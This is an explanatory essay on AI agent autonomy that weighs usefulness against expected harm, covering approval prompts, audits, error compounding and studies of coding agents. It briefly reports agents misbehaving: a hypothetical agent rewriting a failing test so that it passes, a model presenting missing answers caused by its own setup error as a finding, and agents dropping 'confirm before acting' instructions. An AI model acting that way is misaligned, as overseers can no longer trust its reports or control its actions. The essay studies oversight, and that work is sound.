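# AI agent autonomy: usefulness, risk, and human review as the last check on errors

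## AI agents, autonomy and human review

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages, over several steps towards a goal. Companies use agents to write software, research questions, fill in web forms and update customer records. Someone has to decide how often a person should check the agent's work. More frequent checks slow the work down but leave less room for an error to do damage. People often argue that beyond some level of autonomy the damage grows faster than the benefit, and that an agent working without human review has lost the last check on its errors. This argument combines several claims, which can be true or false separately.

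### What counts as an agent

Researchers have not settled on one definition of an AI agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare the definitions of two companies. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic, the maker of Claude, describes systems in which a language model directs its own process and its own use of tools. Both definitions require independence, which makes it hard to study the effects of independence, because a system that stops for permission at every step would hardly qualify as an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) avoids this problem by using a broader definition, an AI system with tools that let it take actions. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, treat autonomy as a matter of degree and look at how much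 work a system does between points of human involvement.

A language model is only one part of an agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes a configured system with four parts: the model, the environment it acts on, the user or institution that delegates the task, and the "harness", which is the software around the model that supplies tools, memory, credentials and approval steps. The same model can therefore be part of very different agents.

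Suppose a software company tests changes on a copy of its web service before releasing them to customers. After an update, people who log in to the test system are logged out within seconds. A developer tells a coding agent to fix it. The agent reads the error log, searches the code, finds a function that compares two times from different time zones, edits the function, runs the automated tests, restarts the login service and logs in with a test account to see whether the session lasts. Each step is an action whose result shapes the next. The agent could also go wrong in many ways, such as stopping the logouts by turning off session expiry altogether, restarting the wrong server, or wiping a table of test accounts that colleagues are using.

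### Autonomy, capability and permissions

Autonomy is the extent to which an agent is designed to act without a person's involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes nearly the same definition, but its "user" may be another AI agent, whereas the argument about human review concerns people. On this definition, developers choose how autonomous an agent is, and users can often adjust this in the settings, so a better model does not automatically make an agent more autonomous.

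An agent's capability is what it is able to do, regardless of what its owners allow. Its permissions are the systems, data and commands it can reach. Feng and colleagues use "agency" to mean something close to permissions. Safin and Balta (2026) do the same in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, and they include both the information an agent can read and the tools it can use.

In the login example each of the three can change while the other two stay put:

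- The developer keeps the model and the credentials as they are and switches off approval prompts, the requests that a person allow one action before the agent takes it. The agent used to stop before each command and now runs to the end. Only its autonomy has gone up.
- The prompts stay off and the model stays the same, but the developer adds credentials for the live customer database. The agent stops no more and no less often than before, yet the worst error open to it is now far worse. Only its permissions have changed.
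- The developer swaps in a stronger model under the same settings and credentials. The old model silenced the symptom by turning off session expiry, and the new one finds the time-zone mistake. That is a change in capability.

Commercial products already separate autonomy from permissions. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, describes one setting for what the agent can technically do (the sandbox mode) and another for when it must stop and ask for approval (the approval policy). One combination lets Codex read files but not change anything, and it never asks for approval, so it has high autonomy with very narrow permissions. Another combination removes both the sandbox and the approvals, which OpenAI advises against.

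*Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from engineers at ExxonMobil (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), compares agents to employees, who may be fully able to do a job alone and still need approval first. Its procedure starts by rating what the system can do, and that rating sets the most autonomy it may have. Reviewers then lower the allowed autonomy until the risk is acceptable, and a system that is too risky even at the lowest level goes back for redesign. Permission can also exceed capability, since, as Zhu and Cai note, a weak model can hold broad credentials.

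An agent's autonomy, its permissions and the quality of its model are separable but can still be related. Safin and Balta argue that an agent with fewer human checks should also have narrower permissions, since fewer people are in a position to correct it. A company that follows this advice reduces permissions as it increases autonomy, while a company in a hurry may increase both. In either case, a comparison of more and less autonomous agents can easily pick up the effect of different permissions or a better model. Measuring the effect of autonomy itself requires keeping permissions and the model the same.

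### Five roles for the person

Feng and colleagues define five levels of agent autonomy by what the user still has to do. The levels range from an agent that waits for instructions to one that takes no further instructions after the first.

| Role of the person | Who plans and acts | The login fault |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (level 1) | The person plans and drives the work; the agent helps on request | The developer hunts for the fault and has the agent explain an error message |
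| Collaborator (level 2) | Both plan, divide the tasks and talk often; the person can take over the agent's work at any time | The developer reproduces the fault in a browser while the agent searches the code |
| Consultant (level 3) | The agent plans and acts over long stretches and comes back for preferences and direction | The agent asks how long a login ought to last, then carries on |
| Approver (level 4) | The agent comes back only when it is stuck, lacks a credential or needs sign-off on a consequential action | The agent settles on a one-day login and waits for a yes before restarting the service |
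| Observer (level 5) | The agent makes every decision; the person can read the activity log and switch the agent off | The developer comes back to a finished repair, good or bad |

The line between consultant (level 3) and approver (level 4) is the hardest to see. Feng and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that writes a report. At level 3, the agent may ask the user how the report should look. At level 4, it has already picked a format and asks the user to confirm it. The agent consults the user in both cases, but the user has much less to decide at level 4.

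Accounts of the top level of autonomy differ on what the human observer can do. In Feng and colleagues' version, the observer cannot steer the agent and has only an emergency off-switch. Safin and Balta borrow the same five roles but let the observer intervene and review exceptions that the system flags. Some researchers argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, and it matters which version they mean.

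The levels describe a configuration, and one product can span several. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 agent products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) put ordinary chat at level 1 and the "deep research" function of the same kind of product at levels 3 to 5. They also found that on business platforms, a person may configure an agent manually, step by step, after which the agent runs at a high autonomy level whenever an email arrives or a database changes. The level can even vary within one task. In Safin and Balta's scheme, adding a compulsory pause before a step moves that step towards the approver level, and removing the pause moves it towards the observer level.

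An agent's capability limits which role is sensible for the user. Feng and colleagues propose a test in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If it falls short, a standby user adds approvals and rejections, then advice, then closer involvement, until the agent reaches that rate. They treat the result as the agent's autonomy level, but they also define autonomy as a design choice, and the test measures only the least help the agent needs to succeed. A developer may still want to approve every command from an agent that needs no help.

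### Where a person can step in

Human review is any step at which a person can stop or correct an agent's action or output. It can happen at five points, from before the first action to long after the last. Setting limits in advance is not review, because there is no action or output to examine yet. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) does count this "a priori control" as a form of oversight, and such limits may well prevent errors.

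The plan is the first thing a developer can review. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a plan mode in which the agent studies the code and proposes changes. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, edits normally stay blocked until the developer approves. A developer who reads the plan for the login fault could notice that the agent intends to turn off session expiry, but could not notice a wrong server name in a command the agent has yet to write. Zhu and Cai make the general point that approving a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the low-level details. Without plan approval, the agent starts at once, based on its own interpretation of the request.

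The next form of human review is the approval prompt for a single action. The person sees the exact command, including the server name, but little of the reasoning behind it. In a long task, the one command that matters may be among hundreds. Developers can remove these prompts selectively. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes autonomy as a setting that operators adjust per task and per tool, so a developer might allow file edits without approval and keep prompts for everything else. Companies can also replace the human reviewer with an automated action check, in which a separate AI model reviews each action and allows or blocks it.

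It also matters who decides when a prompt appears. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, which halts the work at a fixed step whatever the agent has produced, from an escalation, which happens when the agent judges that it should stop. If the developer keeps only the escalations, a person is asked only about the actions that the agent found doubtful, so an agent that is confidently wrong about the server name will not ask.

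A person can watch an agent work and interrupt it, and some products offer a live view for this purpose. This check is lost if the product has no way to steer a task in progress, as Staufer and colleagues found for some browser agents. It is also lost if the developer starts the job and leaves, even though the settings are unchanged and the stop button still works.

The developer can also review the finished work, reading the changed lines of code before they join the company's main copy and rejecting them if needed. Claude Code has a mode for people who prefer this to approving each edit. Without this review, the agent's changes go into use unread. A reviewer can easily reverse edits to code, but not an email the agent has already sent to customers. If the agent has taken an irreversible step before anyone looks, Zhu and Cai write, "the interaction is notification rather than control". Safin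 and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorised it.

The last check is an audit, in which someone reviews the records days or weeks later, perhaps because something broke or as part of a routine sample. An audit usually comes too late to prevent the error it finds, but it can lead to a correction and prevent more errors of the same kind. Audits can lapse without anyone deciding to end them if nobody keeps or reads the records. Codex, for example, can export a log of approval decisions and tool results to a company's own systems, but the export is off by default.

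"Without human review" can describe different arrangements. A developer who switches off approval prompts but still reads the finished code has removed one form of review and kept another. Even the level 5 agent described by Feng and colleagues has a log and an off switch, which allow limited watching and auditing. Human review is entirely absent only when nobody checks at any of the five points.

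### The argument in four premises

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI agents act autonomously, which makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm.

1. More autonomy makes an agent more useful.
2. Expected harm (the probability of each possible error times the damage it would do, summed over all errors) also rises with autonomy, and beyond some point it rises faster than usefulness.
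3. Human reviewers catch errors that nothing else catches.
4. So removing human reviewers removes the last check, the one after which nothing else would stop an error or undo its harm.

Premise 1 compares the same agent, with the same permissions, under more and less review. In the login example, less review saves the time the developer would spend answering prompts and the agent would spend waiting. The premise would fail if the developer's answers improved the repair enough to outweigh the delay, or if unsupervised runs produced bad repairs so often that redoing them took up the hours the developer had saved.

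The second premise contains two claims. The first is that expected harm rises with autonomy. Evidence that harm stays flat as autonomy rises would count against it, which is at least conceivable for an agent that can only read files. The second is that, beyond some point, each further step of autonomy adds more expected harm than usefulness, which requires measuring both on a common scale. If one further step saves 10 hours of work and adds 12 hours of expected damage, that step is a loss, even if the agent as a whole still saves its owners 100 hours. Evidence that usefulness keeps pace with harm would count against this claim, but a defender can reply that the point lies at a higher level of autonomy. The claim is therefore testable only for a stated range of autonomy and a stated kind of task.

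Premise 3 is about unique catches, the errors that one check stops and every other check in place would have let through. A developer's catch of a session expiry error is not unique if the automated tests would have failed on the same change. The premise would be weaker if reviewers let most errors through, or if tests or other software would have stopped most of the errors reviewers catch.

Premise 4 does not follow from premise 3. Suppose an agent is about to wipe the table of test accounts, and a developer at an approval prompt would refuse, but no test or other safeguard would stop it. The refusal is a unique catch. But if last night's backup can restore the accounts in ten minutes, the prompt was not the last check, because the harm could still be undone. A later human reviewer would also count against premise 4, since a company that drops one form of review may keep the others. Conversely,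 a person who approves every prompt may be the last reviewer, yet the company would lose no catches by removing that prompt.

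## What is gained when an agent stops waiting for people

An agent is useful if it produces finished work of acceptable quality with little human time and little money. It can be fast and prolific without being useful. If a coding agent rewrites 400 lines in six minutes but the developer reads them and throws them away, the company has lost the developer's reading time and gained nothing. Testing the first premise, that more autonomy makes an agent more useful, therefore requires figures on accepted work, but most published figures measure something easier to count.

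The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, a measure that counts accepted work. Agents attempt real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and web apps, and human judges count a project as automated only if the result is at least as good as a paid professional's.

Agents can increase the number of code changes much more than the number of finished releases. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, reviews a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Developers saved 40% more changes to their code with autocomplete, 140% more with interactive agents and 180% more with autonomous agents. But those with autonomous agents published only 30% more releases, the versions that users receive. Bhati attributes the gap to reviewing, testing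 and shipping, which people still had to do and which had not sped up nearly as much. Bhati also reviews SWE-chat, a Stanford collection of 6,000 coding-agent sessions, in which only 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into users' saved changes.

Agents cost money too. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). At that price, a company that runs more agents to save an hour of someone's time may spend at least as much as it saves.

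### The review bottleneck

Suppose an agent works on a task for 8 minutes and a person spends another 2 minutes on approvals, for a total of 10 minutes. If a better model halves the agent's time, the total falls to 6 minutes. Even if the agent were infinitely fast, the approvals would still take 2 minutes, so no improvement in the model can make the task more than five times faster. Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law.

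The same two minutes of human approval limit output more as agents get faster. At the agent's present speed, removing approval cuts the task from 10 minutes to 8, which makes it only 1.25 times faster. With an agent ten times as fast, the task would take 2.8 minutes with approval and 0.8 without, so removing approval would make it 3.5 times faster.

The effect is larger when one person oversees several agents. Each task takes an agent 10 minutes, including 2 minutes for the person's approval, so five agents fill the person's hour with approvals and finish 30 tasks. A sixth agent only lengthens the queue. Real requests arrive in bunches, so a queue would form even with fewer than five agents. To complete more tasks with the same person, the company has to reduce the approval time per task.

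| Approval time per task | Most tasks one person can approve in an hour | Agents needed to reach that number |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 30 | 5 |
| 1 minute | 60 | 9 |
| 30 seconds | 120 | 17 |
| None | No limit from approvals | As many as the company will pay for |

Cutting the approval time from 2 minutes to 1 adds 30 tasks an hour, and cutting it to 30 seconds adds another 60. Eliminating approval removes the limit it places on tasks per hour. On this calculation, usefulness can rise more steeply, rather than level off, as the agent comes closer to running alone, and it can jump when the last approval is removed.

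The benefit of removing the last required approval is easiest to see when the person is asleep. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, who started an agent at 10 p.m. The agent ran until 5 a.m. and had three proposed code changes ready in the morning. If it had needed approval at 10.30, it would have sat idle for the rest of the night, whether that was the only approval or the first of forty. Cutting the number of approvals from forty to one would therefore have gained almost nothing; the agent could work through the night only because it needed none. Nuro's engineers still review the finished changes, however, so review still limits how much work gets completed, and that limit can be low. At Google, an engineer who writes an average code change spends about an hour getting it through review, according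 to Bhati.

The calculation leaves out the time people spend writing instructions and repairing faults. If the instructions take 1 minute per task and the approval takes 2, each task takes 3 minutes of human time, so one person can handle 20 tasks an hour. Without the approval, the same person can handle 60, so the gain is threefold instead of unlimited. But if one unapproved task in ten contains a fault that the approver would have stopped, and each fault takes 20 minutes to repair, repairs average 2 minutes per task. The approvals took just as long, so removing them saves no time.

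More generally, dropping an approval saves human time only if

share of tasks with an extra fault × minutes per repair < minutes per approval.

A person who approves without reading prevents no faults, so dropping that approval saves the full two minutes. For faults, this estimate counts only the time people spend repairing them. Damage that cannot be repaired belongs under expected harm.

### What happened when people let agents run

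For its February 2026 study, Anthropic analysed millions of interactions from two sources. The first was Claude Code, a single coding product, where the records cover whole sessions. The second was the API that other companies use to build on Claude. Those records cover thousands of customers, but they show only single actions, which the researchers could not join into sessions. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the records, so they had Claude classify them.

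Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by a user. Only the longest runs changed much over time. The longest one in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. The rise was smooth even when new models came out, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that existing models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. These runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January, possibly because the number of users doubled and the new users brought different work.

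Users also relied less on manual approval as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. But experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have decided that watching was a better use of their time than approving each step. This preference is some evidence of usefulness, though people can also prefer a setting because it is less tedious.

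The finding closest to the first premise comes from Anthropic's staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The drop in interventions did not prevent better results, but it may not have caused them, because the product and the models were improving over the same months and people have less reason to interrupt an agent that makes fewer mistakes. The premise is about the same agent under more and less review, but here the agent and the amount of review both changed. Another limitation is that Claude judged which tasks had succeeded.

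Claude Code's "auto mode" replaces most approval prompts with an automated action check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of auto mode on its business plans submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague usually reviews before they join the main copy. (The match with the 1.25 in the worked example is a coincidence.) These users chose auto mode themselves, and they may well be the developers who use agents most and would submit more anyway. Without a comparison group that received auto mode at random, nobody can tell how much of the 25% the setting produced. The figure also counts pull requests submitted, some of which are rejected.

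Vorwerck reports that, across all use of Claude Code, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. The two figures describe different groups of users, but the gap between them is what we would expect from the bottleneck calculation. Interrupting Claude one-ninth as often does not produce nine times more work if people still have to decide what to build and read the results.

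Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses data from companies whose Claude Code use and GitHub activity it tracks. In the longest runs, agents with little supervision added about 11,800 net lines of code per run, roughly 11 times as many as closely supervised ones. Jellyfish does not know how much of that code was good. It is also unclear whether lighter supervision caused the higher output. People may supervise closely because the task is delicate and needs few lines, or because the agent has already gone wrong.

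Jellyfish's comparison of long and short runs counts output per run, which ignores how long each run took. The very longest runs produced about 20 times as many saved changes as ordinary ones, but they lasted more than 90 minutes, while the median run lasted one minute, so they probably produced fewer changes per minute. That matters little if the agent is cheap to run and the developer spent the 90 minutes on something else, so output per minute of human time is a better measure. Some of the long runs were also mostly waiting. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated tests to finish.

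Customers' own impressions deserve some caution too. Bhati recounts an early-2025 trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in software they knew well. They expected AI tools to make them faster, but they took 19% longer with them. Agents have improved a lot since, so the slowdown is probably out of date, but the developers' misjudgement of their own speed is harder to dismiss.

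### People supply information as well as permission

Removing people even from harmless steps can lead to mistakes, because they do more than approve or reject and often know things that the agent does not. In the login example, the code does not specify how long a session should last. An agent that cannot ask will pick a number, and if the number is wrong, the developer has to redo the repair.

Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. Users most often interrupted to give missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% because the user had changed the requirements. When Claude stopped on its own, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to request missing credentials or access in 12%, and to get approval or confirmation in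 only 11%. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction and the more often the session succeeded. So a knowledgeable person can raise the agent's output by giving better instructions at the start, without approving anything.

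In a 2025 study that Bhati summarises, Microsoft Research observed 19 developers using an interactive agent on 33 real problems from software projects. The developers solved about half of the problems, and those who worked with the agent step by step did better than those who handed over the whole problem at once. Thirty-three problems are too few to show how much better, and a stronger model might need less help. The result still goes against the simple version of the first premise, because the extra human involvement improved the work.

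Some companies try to let agents work without approval but still ask people questions. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company that Vorwerck interviewed, coding agents research a task, challenge their own assumptions and do the work, pausing for a person only when they need context they cannot find. This keeps much of what people contribute and removes most of the waiting. However, it also brings back the overnight problem, because an agent that stops at 10.30 to ask a question is as idle as one that stops for permission.

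Large gains are possible with people still closely involved. METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 with access to internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement for much of this.

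### How much unreviewed work would be usable

An agent that never waits is more useful if people can use what it produces without checking it. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is relevant here. It is the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's estimates as about 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that models were still improving fast and had become harder to measure.

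An agent with a 12-hour horizon fails half of its attempts at tasks of that length, so a company cannot hand over 12 hours of work and count on the result. The estimates are also rough. Lee notes that the 12-hour figure came with a range of 5 to 66 hours. The tasks behind the figure were self-contained and easy to check, unlike much office work.

METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement, and the models did worse on them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, although the newest models came much closer to the required standard than those of a year before.

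OpenAI has measured how often agents succeed at its researchers' real work. From March to October 2026, the estimated share that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks lasting two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those lasting four to eight hours. Success varied widely with the kind of work, from 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model to 35% of those that involved launching it and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

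A company that wants to use an agent's results without reading them would want a success rate well above half. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's earlier benchmark are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times its tasks with generally skilled programmers, and a specialist can be up to ten times faster. The 16-minute figure is approximate because Naam had to adjust OpenAI's figure for vague or impossible requests, but it is far below the 4 hours that one early-2026 model reached on METR's benchmark at the same success rate.

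A success rate of 46% can still be very useful if somebody checks the results. Suppose 100 tasks would each take a researcher three hours, and a researcher can tell a good result from a bad one in 20 minutes. Checking all 100 takes about 33 hours and yields 46 good results. That is roughly 43 minutes of human time for each good result, about a quarter of the time the work would take by hand. Without the check, people spend almost no time, but the company cannot tell the 54 bad results from the 46 good ones. For long tasks, a final review can take little time compared with the work it makes usable, whereas a prompt during the run may leave the agent waiting all night.

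The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could do its own work to the standard it expects of employees. In the October 2026 round, described in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), six models were given 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The top two models met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) stresses that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those results from an employee. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard either, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability.

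Some of the faults would be hard to notice in a finished report. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It had no reason to stop and ask, and it presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the conclusion would have been misled.

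Epoch's tasks are few and reflect one organisation's standards, which may be stricter than most. Other work is better suited to unreviewed agents. Nuro's overnight agents try to improve a score that a computer calculates, so a bad attempt gets a lower score and the agent can try again before anyone arrives. Epoch has dropped basic chart-making from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Hong and colleagues report that the group now partly automates that step. Somebody still has to check for the occasional bad chart, which takes only a glance.

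## How expected harm grows with unreviewed actions

A bad chart costs a glance and a second attempt. If the same agent holds the password to a customer database, an equally careless slip can cost far more, and more again if nobody looks for a week. The harm to expect from an agent therefore depends on more than how often it errs. As a rough formula,

expected harm ≈ unreviewed actions × error rate × spread × damage per error.

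The error rate is the share of actions that go wrong. Spread is the average number of errors that result from one original error, including the original, so it equals 1 when no error leads to another. Damage per error depends mostly on the agent's permissions, but also on how long an error goes unnoticed.

Suppose the agent repairing the login fault runs 100 commands without review and gets 1% of them wrong. Each error takes 30 minutes to fix, and none leads to another. The expected harm is 100 × 0.01 × 1 × 30 minutes, or half an hour of repairs. If the developer reviewed half of the commands and caught every error among them, the expected harm would fall to 15 minutes. The formula multiplies averages, so it is a poor guide to very rare, very large harms.

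Raising autonomy directly changes only the number of unreviewed actions. If everything else stays the same, doubling that number doubles the expected harm. Harm grows faster than that only if the error rate, the spread of errors or the damage per error also increases with autonomy.

### Whether errors compound

A common reason for expecting harm to accelerate is that errors compound over a long run. If an agent has a 1% chance of error on each action, its chance of getting all *n* actions right is 0.99ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as *n* grows.

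| Actions in the run | Chance of at least one error | Expected number of errors | Expected actions after the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 39% | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 63% | 1 | 37 |
| 200 | 87% | 2 | 113 |
| 400 | 98% | 4 | 302 |

The chance of at least one error rises more and more slowly because it cannot exceed 100%. The first 100 actions add 63 percentage points, and the next 100 add 23. The expected number of errors, however, rises by the same amount with each action.

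How expected harm grows depends on whether the damage can repeat. An agent can wipe the table of test accounts only once, so the expected harm from that error follows the chance that it happens at all, and levels off. If every error needs its own repair, the harm follows the expected number of errors. Neither the chance nor the expected number accelerates as unreviewed actions accumulate.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, state that the calculation assumes the agent is equally accurate at every step, one step's error does not affect the next, and the agent never corrects itself. They also draw the hopeful conclusion that a small gain in accuracy per step allows much longer runs. An agent has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error at 99% accuracy per step, and about 693 at 99.9%. If a better model cuts the error rate to a tenth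 and a developer makes runs ten times longer, the expected number of errors per run therefore stays the same. However, this gain comes from the better model, which would have made the shorter runs safer too.

### What could make harm accelerate

The figures in the last column of the table do grow faster than the number of actions. They show how many actions an agent takes after its first error, assuming that nobody notices the error until the run ends. If the agent misreads the error log at its fifth command and blames the way browsers store cookies, every later edit rests on that mistake, and the developer may have to throw all of them away. Going from 10 actions to 100 multiplies this potentially wasted work by more than 80. In very long runs the growth becomes nearly linear, since almost every action then comes after the first error. A check after every ten actions that caught all errors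 would cut the figure for a 100-action run from 37 to about 4, even though the agent would make just as many errors.

Late discovery is common. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,794 runs by coding agents, 1,184 of which failed. In each failed run they looked for the decisive error, the one that settled the outcome. It came at a median of step 7, while the first visible sign of trouble came at around step 16. In one run, an agent using GPT-5 tried to move into a project folder at its second step. The command failed without a message, and the agent built a whole website in the wrong place before an error appeared at step 23. The most common cause of a decisive error, at 31%, was an unchecked assumption about the task or the system, which later steps built on. These figures cover only failed runs by models from 2025, so they do not give the typical delay for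 errors in general.

Errors can also spread, in that one error makes others more likely. If each error triggers *b* further errors on average, and each of those triggers *b* more, one original error leads to a total of

1 + *b* + *b*² + *b*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *b*)

errors, provided that *b* is below 1. With *b* at 0.2 the total is 1.25, with 0.5 it is 2, and with 0.9 it is 10. Spread of this kind makes the line steeper, but once a run is long enough for the chains to play out, the line is straight again. Harm keeps accelerating only if each error triggers at least one more on average.

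Less review could also raise *b*, which seems more likely. Suppose the agent turns off session expiry, which makes an automated test fail, and then rewrites the test so that it passes. A developer who reviewed the first edit would have prevented both errors. If dropping approvals raises *b* from 0.2 to 0.5, expected harm rises by 60% on top of the increase from more unreviewed actions.

Wider permissions increase the damage an error can do. A restart command with the wrong server name may log out a few colleagues if the agent can reach only test systems, and every customer if it can reach the live ones. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes this sort of slip, using the right tool with the wrong recipient or account, as the most common way for a reasonable plan to go wrong in execution. A company that doubles the number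 of unreviewed actions and also grants credentials that double the average damage quadruples its expected harm. If it had left the permissions alone, expected harm would only have doubled, so this is more a reason to restrict permissions than to limit autonomy.

The error rate itself may rise during a long run. When an agent's working memory fills up, the software around it often replaces older material with a summary. Li and colleagues point out that the summary can omit an instruction such as "confirm before acting". An agent that followed the developer's limits for the first hour might therefore stop following them, even without an attacker or a change in the settings.

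### Evidence that errors lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested directly whether earlier errors lead to later ones. They gave language models a list of common words, each with a number attached, and asked for a running total as they supplied the words. The task needs no planning, so a wrong total is simply a slip. They then altered the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model's hundredth answer was, and this happened with larger models too.

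Sinha and colleagues also tested thinking models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models stayed equally accurate even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Today's coding agents mostly run on thinking models, so their earlier errors may now lead to fewer new ones. But the thinking models seem to have stayed accurate by not looking back at their earlier answers, and a coding agent cannot ignore its earlier edits because they are in the files it is working on.

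Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, looked for spread in records of agents at work. They used a self-exciting model, a kind that statisticians also apply to earthquakes and their aftershocks. Each error temporarily raises the rate at which further errors occur, and the effect fades with time. In its simplest form, the error rate at time *t* is

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ *a* · e^(−(*t* − *tᵢ*)/*s*),

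where μ is the rate without any recent errors, the sum runs over all past errors at times *tᵢ*, *a* is the jump in the rate after each error, and *s* sets how slowly the jump fades. Take an agent that normally makes one error every 100 minutes (μ = 0.01), with *a* at 0.05 and *s* at 2 minutes. Just after an error its rate is 0.06 a minute, six times the normal rate. Two minutes later it is about 0.03, and after ten minutes it is almost back to normal. Each error triggers *a* × *s* = 0.1 further errors on average, which is the *b* of the earlier calculation.

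The version that Yan and colleagues fitted uses several fading speeds and, for the coding logs, two types of error: false beliefs about the project and invalid actions. An error of either type can raise the rate of both. In one session, an agent tried to read a script at the wrong location, although its own earlier search had found the right one. Three minutes later, it wrongly reported that a setup step was missing from a file it had already read.

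Their first dataset has 163 logged coding-agent sessions from five software projects. They fitted the model on 85 sessions and tested it on the other 78, which contained 52 errors. A model that took past errors into account predicted the timing and type of these errors better than one that used only the project, the kind of AI model and the time since the session began. The improvement was equivalent to giving each error a probability about a third higher. The second dataset has 9,017 decisions from 950 benchmark runs, with 270 technical failures, such as a command-line call that contained no command. Taking earlier failures into account improved the predictions there as well.

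Better prediction does not establish that one error causes the next, because a hard task produces many errors even if none of them leads to another. If the login code is badly documented, the agent may misread three functions in a row for that reason, and a model with memory will predict the third misreading from the first two. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this, and their comparison model had only a few facts about each task to adjust for difficulty.

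They also call the analysis exploratory. They had already examined the data before settling on the larger test set, and on an earlier, smaller test set they could not distinguish the improvement in timing from zero. The error labels in the coding logs are provisional, and only 23 of the 52 test errors came after another error in the same session. Many of the errors were trivial, such as reading from the wrong location, which wastes a few seconds. The model also treats later errors as no more severe than earlier ones, so it does not show whether damage grows along a chain of errors.

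The study also examines when a person should take over from an agent. In its simulation, switching between the two worked better than leaving either in charge throughout. But the researchers built in the assumption that human checking reduces the spread of errors, so the results are not evidence that it does.

### Agents that correct their own errors

Agents often notice and fix their own errors, but the compounding calculation treats every error as permanent. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents that operate websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of them, or 52%, without help. In a typical case, an agent booking a flight typed the departure city into the browser's address bar, noticed, and reopened the airline's page. Recovery usually took two or three steps. It was more common on desktop tasks (55%)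 than on web tasks (33%), and the newer of two Claude models recovered more often than the older one.

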